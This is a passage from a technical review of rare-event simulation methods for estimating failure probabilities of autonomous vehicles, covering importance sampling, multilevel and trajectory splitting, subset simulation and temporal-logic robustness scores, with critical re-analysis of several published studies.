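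They tested a policy that steers by lidar and an end-to-end policy that also uses camera images. For the lidar policy, the estimates were as follows, in events per million runs with their standard errors:

| Time-to-collision below | Naive, 1.3 million runs | Naive, 100,000 runs | Cross-entropy, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 s | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.15 s | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 100 ± 31.6 | 66.1 ± 15 |
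| 0.19 s | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |
| 0.20 s | 1,860 ± 38 | 1,850 ± 136 | 1,640 ± 140 |

The learned distribution cuts the variance by a factor of about 2.5 at the rarest threshold but gives no gain at 0.20 seconds. At 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the large naive one. This may be chance, but importance sampling often gives estimates that are too low when it misses a few runs with large weights.

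The main result is that the method produces 2 to 20 times as many rare events as naive Monte Carlo. This ratio applies to the distribution after learning, which took 500,000 runs for the lidar policy (100 rounds of 5,000). Learning and estimation together took 600,000 runs, while naive Monte Carlo would have needed only about 250,000 to match the precision at 0.14 seconds. The camera policy, whose simulations run about 15 times slower, is a better case for the method. Learning took 20,000 runs and estimation took 50,000, while naive Monte Carlo would have needed about 320,000 for the same standard error at the rarest threshold.

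In the learned distribution, the surrounding cars box in the car under test, and the cars behind it are about 20% faster. O'Kelly and colleagues left it to future work to find methods that scale better with dimension.

### OpenPilot in a simulated highway

Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha applied AMS to that problem in 2019. They connected OpenPilot, which Comma AI sells, to the open-source driving simulator CARLA. Each run lasts ten seconds and has six vehicles on a highway. OpenPilot ran without the radar it would have in a real car.

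AMS started from 450 random draws of weather and traffic, scored by minimum time-to-collision. For comparison, the researchers also ran about 160,000 naive simulations, or more than 18 days of simulated driving. Even that many runs are too few to estimate the probability of very rare events precisely. An event with a probability of $10^{-4}$ would occur about 16 times, giving a relative error of 25%, and an event with a probability of $10^{-5}$ would occur only once or twice.

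AMS alone reduced the variance by up to ten times compared with naive Monte Carlo, but did worse for events more common than about $10^{-3}$. The error formula given earlier, with the values from the cost table, gives a break-even probability near $6 \times 10^{-3}$. AMS did somewhat worse on OpenPilot than the formula predicts, perhaps because the copies were more correlated.

The larger gain came from combining splitting with importance sampling. Norden and colleagues trained a normalizing flow on the runs that AMS had produced. A normalizing flow is a neural network that turns simple random noise into samples resembling its training data. Because the network is invertible, the tester can also compute the exact density of every sample, and so its likelihood ratio against $P_0$. The flow therefore serves as $q$. It can take far more complicated shapes than the Beta and normal distributions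 of the 2018 study, and it cut the variance by two orders of magnitude. At equal cost per run, a hundredth of the simulations would then give the same precision. (A later method, neural bridge sampling, brings such flows into the intermediate levels as well.)

If AMS never reached a certain kind of failure, the flow trained on its output will rarely generate that kind, and the few such runs it does generate will carry very large weights. The estimates will still be right on average, but most of them will be too low.

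The failures fell into four clusters. A developer can add up the weights of the runs in each cluster to see how much of the failure probability it accounts for, which a falsifier's list of crashes would not show. One failure arose from the interaction between perception and planning. Engineers can easily miss such a fault when they test each component separately, because the perception system may report another car within its stated tolerance and the planner may respond correctly to that report, yet the vehicle still drives into danger. O'Kelly and colleagues had argued for testing the whole system because flaws often occur at poorly specified interfaces.

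### When the estimate is unbiased

Whether splitting with MCMC is unbiased, as Norden and colleagues claim, depends on how the tester sets the levels.

With levels fixed in advance, the claim holds even if the MCMC moves mix badly. Take two levels, with $L_2 = \gamma$. A fraction $R_1$ of $N$ independent runs scores below $L_1$. The tester copies the survivors at random, moves each copy, and finds a fraction $R_2$ below $L_2$. If there are no survivors, the estimate is zero. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that a move from $x$ ends below $L_2$. Given the first stage, the expected value of $R_2$ is the average of $g$ over the survivors, so

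$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[R_1R_2] &= \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i)<L_1\}\,g(X_i)\Big]\\
&= P_0\big(f(X)<L_1\big)\;\mathbb{E}\big[g(X)\,\big|\,f(X)<L_1\big]\\
&= P_0\big(f(X)<L_1\big)\;P_0\big(f(X)<L_2\,\big|\,f(X)<L_1\big) = p.
\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses only the fact that the move preserves the conditional distribution below $L_1$. Repeating the argument extends the result to any number of levels.

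This proof does not hold for adaptive levels, because the tester chooses $L_1$ by looking at the same runs that then serve as starting points. The OpenPilot study combined adaptive levels with MCMC, so the proof by Bréhier and colleagues for independent replacements does not cover it either, and some bias is likely. A tester who wants an unbiased estimate can use one AMS run to find good levels, then fix those levels and compute the estimate from a new run.

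An unbiased estimate can still be wrong in the same direction most of the time. Suppose 45 of 450 initial runs survive the first stage, and the policy has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Rear-end collisions develop from settings that make up, on average, 98% of the survivors. Side collisions develop from the other 2%, which are much more likely to end in failure. In 40% of such tests, none of the 45 survivors belongs to that 2%. If small moves can't get from one group of settings to the other, the estimates from those tests will average $5 \times 10^{-5}$, half the true total. Those from the remaining tests will average about $1.3 \times 10^{-4}$, which makes the overall mean correct.

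Repeating the test would probably expose this case, since the results would differ. But if the dangerous settings for side collisions make up only 0.1% of the runs below the first level, 96% of tests will miss them, so ten tests in a row will probably all give about the same wrong answer.

More moves per copy help only if a chain of small changes connects the two regions without rising above the level. *Asymptotic subset simulation* (2025) makes the same criticism in structural engineering, that MCMC may fail to carry samples to the important failure regions. In response, *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling, keeping several sampling distributions at once and refining them step by step. The four OpenPilot clusters are the kinds of failure that the search could reach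 from 450 starting points, and there may be others.

### Cut-ins, lane changes and car-following

The most thorough test of subset simulation in driving used a simpler system. *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation* (Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely a car with adaptive cruise control is to injure someone when another car cuts in ahead of it. The team, mostly from the Swedish company Zenseact, fitted a statistical model to 12,443 recorded cut-ins. In this model, $X$ has 15 components: twelve coefficients for the other car's path, the duration of the scene, and the starting position and speed of the car under test.

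The cruise control was so safe that a naive reference estimate would have required several billion runs. The researchers therefore cut its sensing range to 30 metres to imitate a fault, and sampled only from the part of the traffic model that produced the most collisions.

The safety score first measures how much of the available braking power the car would have needed to avoid a crash. Once a crash is certain, the score keeps falling as the impact speed rises, so the search continues from mild collisions to severe ones. Published injury curves then convert each impact speed into probabilities of serious and critical injury. The estimate combines runs from all levels, weighting each run by the probability of reaching its level, so one test estimates both probabilities.

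Only about 6% of the initial runs had a meaningful braking value. Keeping the usual 10% would have filled part of the next stage with runs whose score gave the search no direction. Gyllenhammar and colleagues therefore drew 20,000 initial runs and kept 5%, then used 10,000 runs and a 10% share at each later level. They repeated the whole test 36 times, at about 96,000 simulations each, and compared the results with 193 million naive runs. The probabilities per million cut-ins were:

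| Injury | Subset simulation, mean of 36 tests | Standard deviation between tests | Naive Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or worse | 21 | 2.5 | 6.6 |
| Critical or worse | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.53 |

The estimates are three to four times too high, although the 36 tests agree to within about 13%. The reference's relative error is at most 3% for serious injuries and 10% for critical ones, which is too small to explain the gap. Without the reference, a developer would have had little reason to doubt such consistent estimates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates with no indicator of statistical validity, but here a standard deviation would have been misleading.

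Gyllenhammar and colleagues called their estimator unbiased, reasoning that the samples at each level follow the correct distribution. They suggest that the injury curves may be responsible for the gap, since subset simulation reaches very fast impacts that the naive runs never did. None of the 193 million naive runs had a 40% or higher chance of critical injury. But such impacts are too rare to explain the gap. If their probability were above 0.016 per million, 193 million runs would very likely have included at least one. Even at that probability, and even if every such impact caused a critical injury, they would account for only about 1% of the gap.

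The way the weights were calculated could explain part of the discrepancy. The published formula uses the same surviving share for every level, although the first level kept 5% and the others kept 10%. Using 10% for the first level too would double the weight of every later level. The researchers don't say whether they adjusted for this, but even if they didn't, a factor of about 1.6 to 2 would remain unexplained.

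The bias also changes the efficiency comparison. Gyllenhammar and colleagues stress that they needed three orders of magnitude fewer simulations than the reference, but the reference was also far more accurate. When both bias and spread are counted, one of their tests has a typical error of about 220% of the reference value for serious injuries and 320% for critical ones. Naive Monte Carlo with the same 96,000 runs would have an error of at most 125% for serious injuries and up to 440% for critical ones. Splitting was therefore ahead only for the rarer outcome in this experiment.

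The search also revealed that the traffic model did not require the other car to start in the adjacent lane. In some of the most severe collisions, that car started almost directly ahead. These runs count towards the estimate because the model gives them nonzero probability, even if they are not cut-ins in the usual sense.

Åsljung, Zandén and colleagues (2021) had already studied the choice of safety score for cut-ins. In *On Automated Vehicle Collision Risk Estimation using Threat Metrics in Subset Simulation*, they steered subset simulation with several common measures of danger. All of them gave failure rate estimates relatively close to a naive reference, though some did better than others. The score can also affect what counts as a failure. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time-to-collision from the centre of the car and ended the run at impact, so sideswipes reached lower values than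 front or rear collisions. At small thresholds, their "dangerous events" therefore included many sideswipes.

Two further studies cover other scenarios. Zhang, Peng and colleagues applied subset simulation to lane changes in 2018. According to Gyllenhammar and colleagues, they estimated only collisions, not injury severity. Ji and colleagues used adaptive MCMC in a 2025 study of car-following, according to Song and colleagues. Adaptive MCMC generally adjusts its proposals as it runs, because a fixed step size can be too small at the first level and too large at the last, where the dangerous region is much smaller.

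### How many settings are too many

The Volvo Cars practitioners' objection to the number of scenario variables applies even to simple traffic situations. They also found it unclear which variables the studies include or how the studies handle so many. The engineering literature is more optimistic about splitting in high dimensions. *Imprecise Subset Simulation* (2021) attributes the popularity of subset simulation to its efficiency in high-dimensional spaces, but adds that its accuracy can depend strongly on the MCMC sampler. *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) also credits the method with the potential to handle many dimensions, "despite some limitations".

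The sampler matters because some moves produce proposals that are almost always rejected when the vector has many components. Suppose the tester adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every component of a standard normal vector, then accepts or rejects the whole vector by its likelihood. Before checking the safety score, the tester accepts about a third of the proposals with 15 components, but fewer than one in a million with 400. The move on $Z$ given above avoids this problem because it preserves the base distribution exactly, in any number of dimensions. The tester then rejects a proposal only when the new run scores above the level.

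A problem with 15 settings can be harder than one with 400 if its failures lie in separate pockets and the larger problem's safety score depends smoothly on only a few settings. The tester of a black box doesn't know in advance which kind of problem they have. Repeating the test with more initial runs may reveal new clusters of failures, but this check will also miss any kind of failure that is rare enough at the first level.

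A better sampler also has to be given the base distribution. Song and colleagues note that statistical models of traffic have to capture complex correlations and nonlinear relationships, and this becomes harder with every added setting. The 12,443 cut-ins were enough to fit a 15-component model, but it still allowed cars to start in the wrong lane.

Sensor noise can be difficult to handle even when its distribution is simple. A ten-second run with a hundred time steps and four errors per step has 400 noise values, and their effects interact through the control loop, so changing the noise in the first second changes where the car is in the fifth. A move that perturbs all 400 values may therefore destroy the sequence of events that brought the run close to failure.

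## Splitting a simulation partway through

In trajectory splitting, the tester stops a run when it first enters a level, saves the whole state of the simulation, copies it, and continues each copy with new random numbers. Each copy therefore keeps the events that brought the run close to failure. If the detector lost the slow car in the first second and the car under test is now steering into a closing gap, every copy starts from that situation and differs only in the sensor errors that follow.

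### Copying a run when it enters a level

Let $f_t$ be the safety score of the run up to time step $t$. For the minimum time-to-collision, this is the lowest value so far. It can only fall as the run continues, so a run that has entered a level stays below it. The run enters level $L_k$ at step

$$\tau_k = \min\{t : f_t < L_k\},$$

and misses the level if this does not happen by the final step $T$.

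Every copy is already below the level, so the tester has no proposals to reject. The copies also take less simulated time than complete runs. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 copies of the lane change at each of four stages, and a tenth of them reach the next level, at one, two and three seconds into the lane change. The tester stops a copy once it enters the next level and runs the others to the end of the four seconds. This takes at most 9,400 seconds of simulated driving, while the 3,700 complete runs in the earlier example take 14,800. Counting runs would miss this saving. López and Azarbahram (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks*, count simulated time steps instead.

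Copies of one run have the same history up to the split. If early events have already determined the outcome, ten copies provide little more information than one.

### Why the fractions still multiply

Here $S_t$ is the whole state of the simulation at step $t$, including the time itself. The simulation has the Markov property if, given $S_t$, its future does not depend on its earlier states. The strong Markov property extends this to a random step, such as $\tau_k$, provided the tester can recognise that step without looking ahead. The first entry into a level meets this condition, but the closest approach between two cars does not, because the tester can identify it only after seeing the cars move apart. In copies made at that point and continued with new randomness, the cars might get closer still.

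Take two levels, with $L_2 = \gamma$, and let $h(s)$ be the probability that a run continued from state $s$ enters $L_2$ in time. By the strong Markov property,

$$p = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\tau_1 \le T\}\,h(S_{\tau_1})\big] = P_0(\tau_1 \le T)\;\mathbb{E}\big[h(S_{\tau_1}) \,\big|\, \tau_1 \le T\big].$$

The second factor is the average of $h$ over the states in which runs enter the first level, and the saved states are a sample of those states. If the tester gives each saved state the same expected number of copies, the fraction of copies that enter $L_2$ estimates this factor. The earlier proof for MCMC moves with fixed levels then applies with $h(S_{\tau_1})$ in place of $g(X)$, so the product of the fractions is unbiased for any number of levels. As before, the proof does not cover levels that the tester sets by looking at the runs. *Random Assignment Versus Fixed Assignment in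 Multilevel Importance Splitting* (Ma and Blom, 2022) describes the continuous-time version.

### What the saved state has to contain

The proof works only if $S_t$ contains everything that influences the rest of the run. For an autonomous system, that goes well beyond the positions and speeds of the vehicles:

| Part of the simulation | What to save | Possible result of losing it |
|---|---|---|
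| Physics | Position, speed, wheel and suspension motion, contact forces | The car moves differently after the restart |
| Other road users | Manoeuvre in progress, reaction timer, driving style | A car halfway through a merge stops merging |
| Tracking filter | Estimated positions, their uncertainty, count of missed detections | The policy loses track of a hidden car |
| Recurrent network | Internal values computed from earlier observations | The policy acts as if the scene had just begun |
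| Planner | Previous plan, if the next search starts from it (a "warm start") | The planner settles on a different manoeuvre |
| Message queues | Sensor reports and commands still in transit | A delayed brake command never arrives |

Suppose a tracker deletes a car after three missed detections in a row, and deleting it always leads to a crash. Only three steps matter, and the detector has a 10% chance of missing the car at each, so the failure probability is $0.1^3 = 0.001$. A tester sets a level that runs enter after two misses, which 1% of them do. From there, one more miss causes the crash, so 10% of the copies should fail, and the product is the correct 0.001. If the tester restores the vehicles but resets the tracker, the tracker's count of missed detections goes back to zero. One more miss then can't delete the car, so no copy crashes and the estimate is zero, however many copies the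 tester runs.

This mistake is easy to make when reimplementing a published algorithm. In the lane-change study by Innes and Ramamoorthy, the tracker combines several motion models and updates its belief in each with every observation. Their pseudocode copies the vehicles' states, the actions and the safety scores up to the split, but doesn't list the observations or the tracker's estimates. A reimplementation also has to copy the tracker or rebuild its estimates from saved observations. Their planner is less of a problem because it first solves a simplified version of each planning problem, which ensures that it always has a feasible action.

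The tester has to give each copy of the simulation a new random seed. A complete copy of the computer's memory includes the random number generator's state, so without a new seed every copy would draw the same sensor errors and repeat the original run exactly.

Events drawn in advance cause a similar problem. If a simulation starts with a pedestrian scheduled to step out after 3.2 seconds, all the copies inherit that time. The tester can draw a new time for each copy, but only from the distribution of times given that the pedestrian has not yet moved. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) covers such models, in which the state includes timer values. If sensor errors are correlated over time, each copy's new errors also have to continue from the saved ones.

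### Saving and restoring in a real simulator

A simulator must be able to save and restore its state, and to continue each copy with new randomness independent of the other copies. López and Azarbahram consider both requirements mild and note that the vast majority of simulators for communication networks meet them.

Driving simulators can be harder to save and restore. The policy may consist of several programs that exchange messages, with part of its memory on a graphics processor. The tester has to stop all the programs at the same simulated moment and restore them together. After the restore, any program that reads the computer's own clock will get a later time than when it was stopped, even though no simulated time has passed.

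Replay doesn't need a snapshot. The tester reruns the simulation from the beginning with the original seeds and switches to new ones at the split, much as Lee and colleagues replayed seeds to return to a point in an aircraft encounter. This works for software whose memory the tester can't read, but each copy must repeat the run up to the split. The example above would take about 15,400 seconds of simulated driving, slightly more than splitting over settings. Replay also requires the simulator to reproduce a run exactly, which parallel computation can prevent.

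Before relying on snapshots, a tester can check that a run restored with its original random numbers matches the original run to the end, and that two copies with different seeds diverge. If the restored run differs from the original, the saved state is incomplete or the software is not deterministic.

Replacing part of the system with a statistical model makes snapshots simpler. With Innes and Ramamoorthy's model of the lidar detector's errors, for example, a snapshot doesn't need to include point clouds or the detector's memory. López and Azarbahram go further and train a diffusion model to replace a wireless network simulator. For splitting, the model has to be able to continue a partly finished history from any saved state, as well as produce plausible histories from the beginning.

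### Where the randomness enters

How much trajectory splitting gains depends on when the simulator draws its random conditions.

Copying runs achieves nothing if the simulator makes all its random draws at the start. Suppose a run's weather, starting gap and traffic are random but everything afterwards is deterministic. Of 1,000 runs, 100 enter the first level, and the tester makes ten copies of each. All ten copies behave identically, so the fraction that enters the next level is the same as it would be for the original 100 without copying. The product of these fractions is the share of the original 1,000 runs that fail, which is the naive Monte Carlo estimate. At a failure probability of $10^{-4}$, that estimate would be zero in about 90% of tests of 1,000 runs. Such scenarios need splitting over settings, which Norden and colleagues used for OpenPilot.

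Trajectory splitting works much better when there is noise at every time step. Suppose the detector has a 1% chance of missing the slow car at each of the 40 steps, independently, and a policy crashes once the detector has missed the car five times. The failure probability is $4.9 \times 10^{-5}$. If each miss counts as a level, the chances of going from one level to the next are 33%, 18%, 12%, 9% and 7%. With 1,000 copies per stage, splitting has a relative error of about 19%, using an approximation that combines the errors of the separate stages and ignores the dependence between copies. The real error is somewhat larger, because runs that reach a level early have more time left for further misses. Naive Monte Carlo with the same 5,000 runs has a relative error of 202%.

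Other failures come from a single late event. Suppose the lidar goes blank in the last half-second of one run in 100,000 and this always causes a crash. The safety score before the blackout does not predict whether it will happen. Even if the tester copies the runs with the smallest safety margin at every level, each copy still has a 1-in-100,000 chance of a blackout, so 1,000 copies will miss it 99% of the time. López and Azarbahram therefore require the score to deteriorate before failure becomes irreversible. No score computed from the traffic can do that here. Importance sampling handles this case easily because the tester can raise the probability of a blackout to 10% and count each resulting crash as 0.0001.

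Splitting over settings can handle some late events that trajectory splitting can't. Suppose the car in front brakes once, near the end, with a random force, and only very hard braking causes a crash. Before the braking starts, the score doesn't predict the crash. Once it starts, the force is part of the saved state, so all copies share it. But if the force is one component of $X$, an MCMC move can increase it slightly at each level until the cars collide.

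Many scenarios draw some random values once, such as the starting gap, and others at every step, such as sensor errors. Copies made partway through a run inherit its starting gap, so if failure requires an unusually short gap, some of the first 1,000 runs must already have one. L'Ecuyer, Botev and Kroese study generalized splitting, which modifies the classical method by copying and varying a realization of all the random variables in the problem. This treats the starting gap and the sensor errors alike, but the tester again needs moves that change an entire run while preserving what made it dangerous.

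### The interacting particle system

Engineers often call each copy a particle and the whole procedure an interacting particle system. The tester fixes a series of nested danger zones in advance, the last of which is failure itself, and starts $N$ particles, each with its own complete state. Ma and Blom divide each round into four steps:

1. Mutation. Continue every particle with new randomness until it enters the next zone or the time runs out.
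2. Conditioning. Count the $N_S$ particles that entered in time. The fraction $N_S/N$ estimates the conditional probability for this zone.
3. Selection. Keep the states in which those particles entered, and discard the other particles.
4. Splitting. Copy the kept states until there are $N$ particles again, then return to mutation.

After the last zone, the tester multiplies the fractions.

The copying rule in step 4 affects the variance. With 100 particles and 30 survivors, the simplest rule draws 100 new particles at random from the survivors, with replacement. On average, one of the 30 gets no copies and others get too many. Fixed assignment copies the survivors as evenly as possible, giving each one three copies and ten randomly chosen survivors a fourth. Ma and Blom prove that fixed assignment never has a higher variance than three rules that rely more on chance. In this example, it removes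 93% of the variance that random copying adds, according to their formulas.

The total variance falls by much less, because each copy's future is still random. If half of the 30 survivors have a 20% chance of reaching the next zone and the others have none, fixed assignment lowers the variance of the fraction of copies that reach it, given these survivors, by about 10%. Fixed assignment requires no extra computation, so there is little reason not to use it. The proof covers processes that move continuously, but a driving simulation usually also contains sudden changes, such as a car's decision to abandon a manoeuvre.

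Alternatively, each run can be given a fixed number of copies whenever it enters a level. With ten copies and a 20% chance of reaching the next level, the number of runs doubles at every level and is about 1,000 times larger after ten levels. With a 5% chance, it halves each time. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) proves exactly when the number stays manageable as the event gets rarer. Roughly, the score must not trigger copying faster than the probability of getting that far falls. RESTART limits the number by merging copies that fall back below a level, while keeping $N$ fixed avoids the problem altogether.

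Splitting can still end in extinction, in which no particle enters the next zone and the estimate is zero. If each of 100 particles has a 1% chance of entering, this happens in 37% of tests. Leaving these zeros out of the average over repeated tests would make the estimate too high. López and Azarbahram reduce the risk of extinction by launching copies at a difficult level until enough of them reach the next zone or the computing budget runs out. Stopping after a set number of successes slightly biases the fraction of successful copies as an estimate of the chance of success, so they also study how this bias shrinks with more runs.

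### Two cars changing into one lane

*Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (Zaker, Blom and colleagues, 2024) applies the interacting particle system with fixed assignment to a lane change. Two self-driving cars travel at 20 metres per second in the outer lanes of a three-lane road, and both move into the same gap in the middle lane. The car on the right receives information about the other once they are close enough. After a random reaction delay, it computes the time-to-collision and turns back if this is ten seconds or less. The car on the left does not react.

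A proportional-derivative (PD) controller steers both cars. It turns the wheels in proportion to the remaining sideways distance and reduces the angle as the sideways speed grows. The cars have no cameras or neural networks. Random motion disturbs their positions throughout the run, so copies of the run made partway through soon follow different paths.

Six nested ellipses around each car define the levels. A run enters a level when the two cars' ellipses for that level first overlap, and a collision occurs when the innermost ellipses overlap. Zaker and colleagues used 100 particles and averaged 100 repetitions for each size of the awareness zone, a larger ellipse within which the cars can exchange information.

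The estimated collision probability fell from $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ to $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$, a factor of about 350, as the awareness zone's half-length grew from 5.0 to 5.5 metres and its half-width from 1.8 to 2.0 metres, about 10% each.

A rough calculation shows that such a steep fall is plausible. The reaction delay follows a Rayleigh distribution, so the probability that the car still has not reacted after $t$ seconds is $e^{-t^2/(2 \times 0.6^2)}$. The calculation assumes that the cars travel side by side, approach each other at a steady speed, and collide if the car has not reacted by the time they would touch. A collision probability of $1.9 \times 10^{-4}$ corresponds to about 2.5 seconds between awareness and contact. The larger zone adds 27% to that time, which lowers the probability to about $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$, within a factor of two of the splitting estimate.

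The same delay shows how large an error a missing piece of state can cause. The delay follows a Rayleigh distribution, so the car becomes more likely to react the longer it has been aware of the other car, and the saved state has to include the time since awareness began. If the tester reset that time to zero once, halfway through the 2.5 seconds, the estimated probability of no reaction would be 1.3% instead of 0.017%, about 77 times too high. The saved state can omit the model's other timer, which sets the next small random jump in position. Its waiting time is exponential, so the time already waited doesn't affect the time remaining, and the algorithm can draw a new waiting time at each restart.

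The comparison with Monte Carlo is harder to interpret. The table gives the published results for the four largest awareness zones, where "scale" is the zone's size relative to the collision ellipse. The last two columns are calculated from the splitting estimates.

| Scale of awareness zone | Splitting | Monte Carlo | Collisions expected in 10,000 runs | Collisions expected in 1 million runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
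| 1.6275 | $8.6 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 0.9 | 86 |
| 1.6725 | $7.6 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0.08 | 7.6 |
| 1.7 | $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0.03 | 2.9 |
| 1.7375 | $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | 0.005 | 0.5 |

The Monte Carlo value of $7.9 \times 10^{-5}$ cannot have come from 100 times 100 runs, the number used for the particle system, because every result would then be a multiple of $10^{-4}$. If the value is exact, the number of runs was one million or a multiple of it, since 79 collisions in a million runs would give that figure. With one million runs, the two methods would agree well, because the Monte Carlo value would have a relative error of about 11%.

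If the Monte Carlo test at scale 1.6725 used a million runs, the splitting estimate implies 7.6 expected collisions and about a 0.05% chance of seeing none, so the estimate would probably be too high there. If the test used only 10,000 runs, a zero was almost certain and is no evidence either way. The zero at 1.7375 would not be surprising even with a million runs.

The splitting estimates are also uncertain. For a probability of $5.4 \times 10^{-7}$, six equal factors would each be about 9%, so about nine of 100 copies would survive each level. Ignoring dependence between copies, a single repetition would have a relative error of about 78%, and the average of 100 repetitions about 8%. Unequal factors or strongly dependent copies would increase both errors. The 100 repetitions require at most 60,000 partial runs, so at this probability the method would still need far less computation than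 naive Monte Carlo, even if its true error were several times larger.

*ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2025) presents the lane change as a benchmark and reprints the study's results. The report comes from ARCH, an annual "friendly competition" between tools for verifying control systems. It cites the splitting algorithm's non-zero estimates, where Monte Carlo gave zeros, as evidence of the algorithm's precision. But a non-zero estimate can still be wrong, and the zeros mean little without the number of runs behind them. The report's overview of which tools have solved which benchmarks has no column for the lane change. Its "autonomous vehicle" column refers to a different problem, in which the tools design a controller. Zaker, Blom and their colleague Lavaei also co-wrote the report, so it is not an independent check.

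Few if any driving studies since 2024 appear to have copied simulations partway through a run to estimate a failure probability. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) uses a similar technique. It sets up a driving simulator from a recorded trajectory, then simulates forward to test how an automated car would have handled the situation. Starting from a recorded conflict makes dangerous runs common, but a failure rate measured from there is only the last factor in the product. Estimating the full probability would also require knowing how often ordinary traffic leads to such a conflict.

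## Traffic rules as a measure of distance to failure

To split a run partway through, the tester needs a safety score for the unfinished run. Minimum time-to-collision is one such score, but it only measures how close the run came to a crash. A car can also fail by tailgating, braking hard for no reason or holding up the traffic behind it. Innes and Ramamoorthy cover these failures by writing traffic rules in signal temporal logic and using the robustness of a rule as the safety score.

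### One rule as a formula

In 2020, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, turned the rules for German motorways into logical formulas. They drew on German traffic law, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions. One rule requires a car to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. If another car cuts in and makes the gap too short, the driver has a grace period of $t_c$ seconds to restore it:

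$$\square\big(\text{same lane} \wedge \text{ahead} \wedge \neg\, O_{[0,t_c]}(\text{cut-in starts}) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{safe gap}\big).$$

The box means "always", $\wedge$ means "and", $\neg$ means "not", and $O_{[0,t_c]}$ means "at least once in the last $t_c$ seconds". Signal temporal logic also has an operator $\Diamond$ for "eventually", which refers to future times, and one for "until".

The safe distance is the gap that lets a car stop in time if the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. For a car at speed $v$ behind a vehicle at speed $v_p$, it is

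$$d_{\text{safe}} = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_p^2}{2b_p} + v\,t_d,$$

where $b$ and $b_p$ are the strongest braking of the two vehicles and $t_d$ is the reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues use 10 and 10.5 metres per second squared, a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and a grace period of three seconds. At 20 metres per second behind a car doing 10, the safe distance is $20 - 4.8 + 6$, or 21.2 metres. The rule is still in use. *SanDRA* (2025), a system that checks the driving decisions of a large language model, takes it as its running example.

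### From true or false to a number

In the earlier aircraft example, the robustness was the larger of two margins at each moment and the lowest such value over the whole run. Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, give the usual definitions for every part of a formula:

| Part of the formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| A condition $g > 0$ | The value of $g$ |
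| "Not" | The same number with its sign reversed |
| "And" | The minimum of the parts |
| "Or" | The maximum of the parts |
| "Always" | The minimum over the time window |
| "Eventually", "once" | The maximum over the time window |

Other definitions exist, but *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) describes this one as the most common in testing and monitoring.

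An implication "if A, then B" is the same as "not A, or B". At time $i$, the safe-distance rule therefore has the robustness

$$r_i = \max\Big(-\ell_i,\; -a_i,\; \max_{i-t_c \le j \le i} c_j,\; d_i - d_{\text{safe},i}\Big),$$

where $\ell$, $a$ and $c$ are the numbers for "same lane", "ahead" and "cut-in starts", and $d$ is the gap. The robustness of the whole run is the smallest $r_i$. Suppose the slower car has been ahead in the same lane for a long time. A gap of 25 metres gives a robustness of 3.8, and a gap of 18 metres gives −3.2, which breaks the rule. If that car had cut in a second ago, $c$ would have been positive within the window, and the gap of 18 metres would be allowed.

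The gap has an obvious numerical measure, but many conditions don't. Maierhofer and colleagues define a cut-in by the lanes a car occupies, its sideways position and its heading, and their definition only returns true or false. To get one value of $c$, we have to choose how to combine metres and angles. That choice doesn't affect which runs break the rule, but it can change how runs are ranked by closeness to failure, and splitting uses that ranking to set its levels. In *Model Predictive Robustness of Signal Temporal Logic Predicates*, Lin, Li and Althoff (2022) point out that an inaccurate value for one condition makes the robustness of the whole formula inaccurate.

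### Earlier work: levels from parts of a formula

Computer scientists had already combined splitting with logic in statistical model checking, which uses simulation to estimate the probability that a system satisfies a formula. In 2013, Jegourel, Legay and Sedwards broke a formula into a series of increasingly strict properties and scored a run by how many it satisfied (*Importance Splitting for Statistical Model Checking Rare Properties*). In one example, 100 philosophers share chopsticks, and the rare event is that a particular philosopher finishes eating within seven steps. The levels are trying to pick up a chopstick, holding one, holding two, eating, and putting both down.

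Another example, with a known answer, is a system of 12 components that fail and are repaired. The rare event is that all 12 are down at once before the system returns to full working order, and the levels are defined by the number of failed components. The splitting estimates averaged $1.34 \times 10^{-7}$ over 100 repetitions, compared with an exact value of $1.18 \times 10^{-7}$. The standard deviation of the estimate from a single repetition was 69% of the exact value.

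Innes and Ramamoorthy consider such heuristic decompositions unsuitable for systems like cars. But these decompositions differ less from robustness than that suggests, because a count of failed components, or of molecules in a third example, is already a measure of distance. Robustness adds a systematic way to get such a measure from a rule with several conditions and time windows, once each condition has a numerical value.

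### Monitoring a run while splitting it

Innes and Ramamoorthy use adaptive multilevel splitting, with copies that start partway through a surviving run. At each stage, the algorithm discards the $K$ runs with the highest final robustness, and it stops when the level reaches zero. It also requires the robustness of each run up to every time step, because a copy starts at the first step where the robustness of the survivor's run up to that step was below the level.

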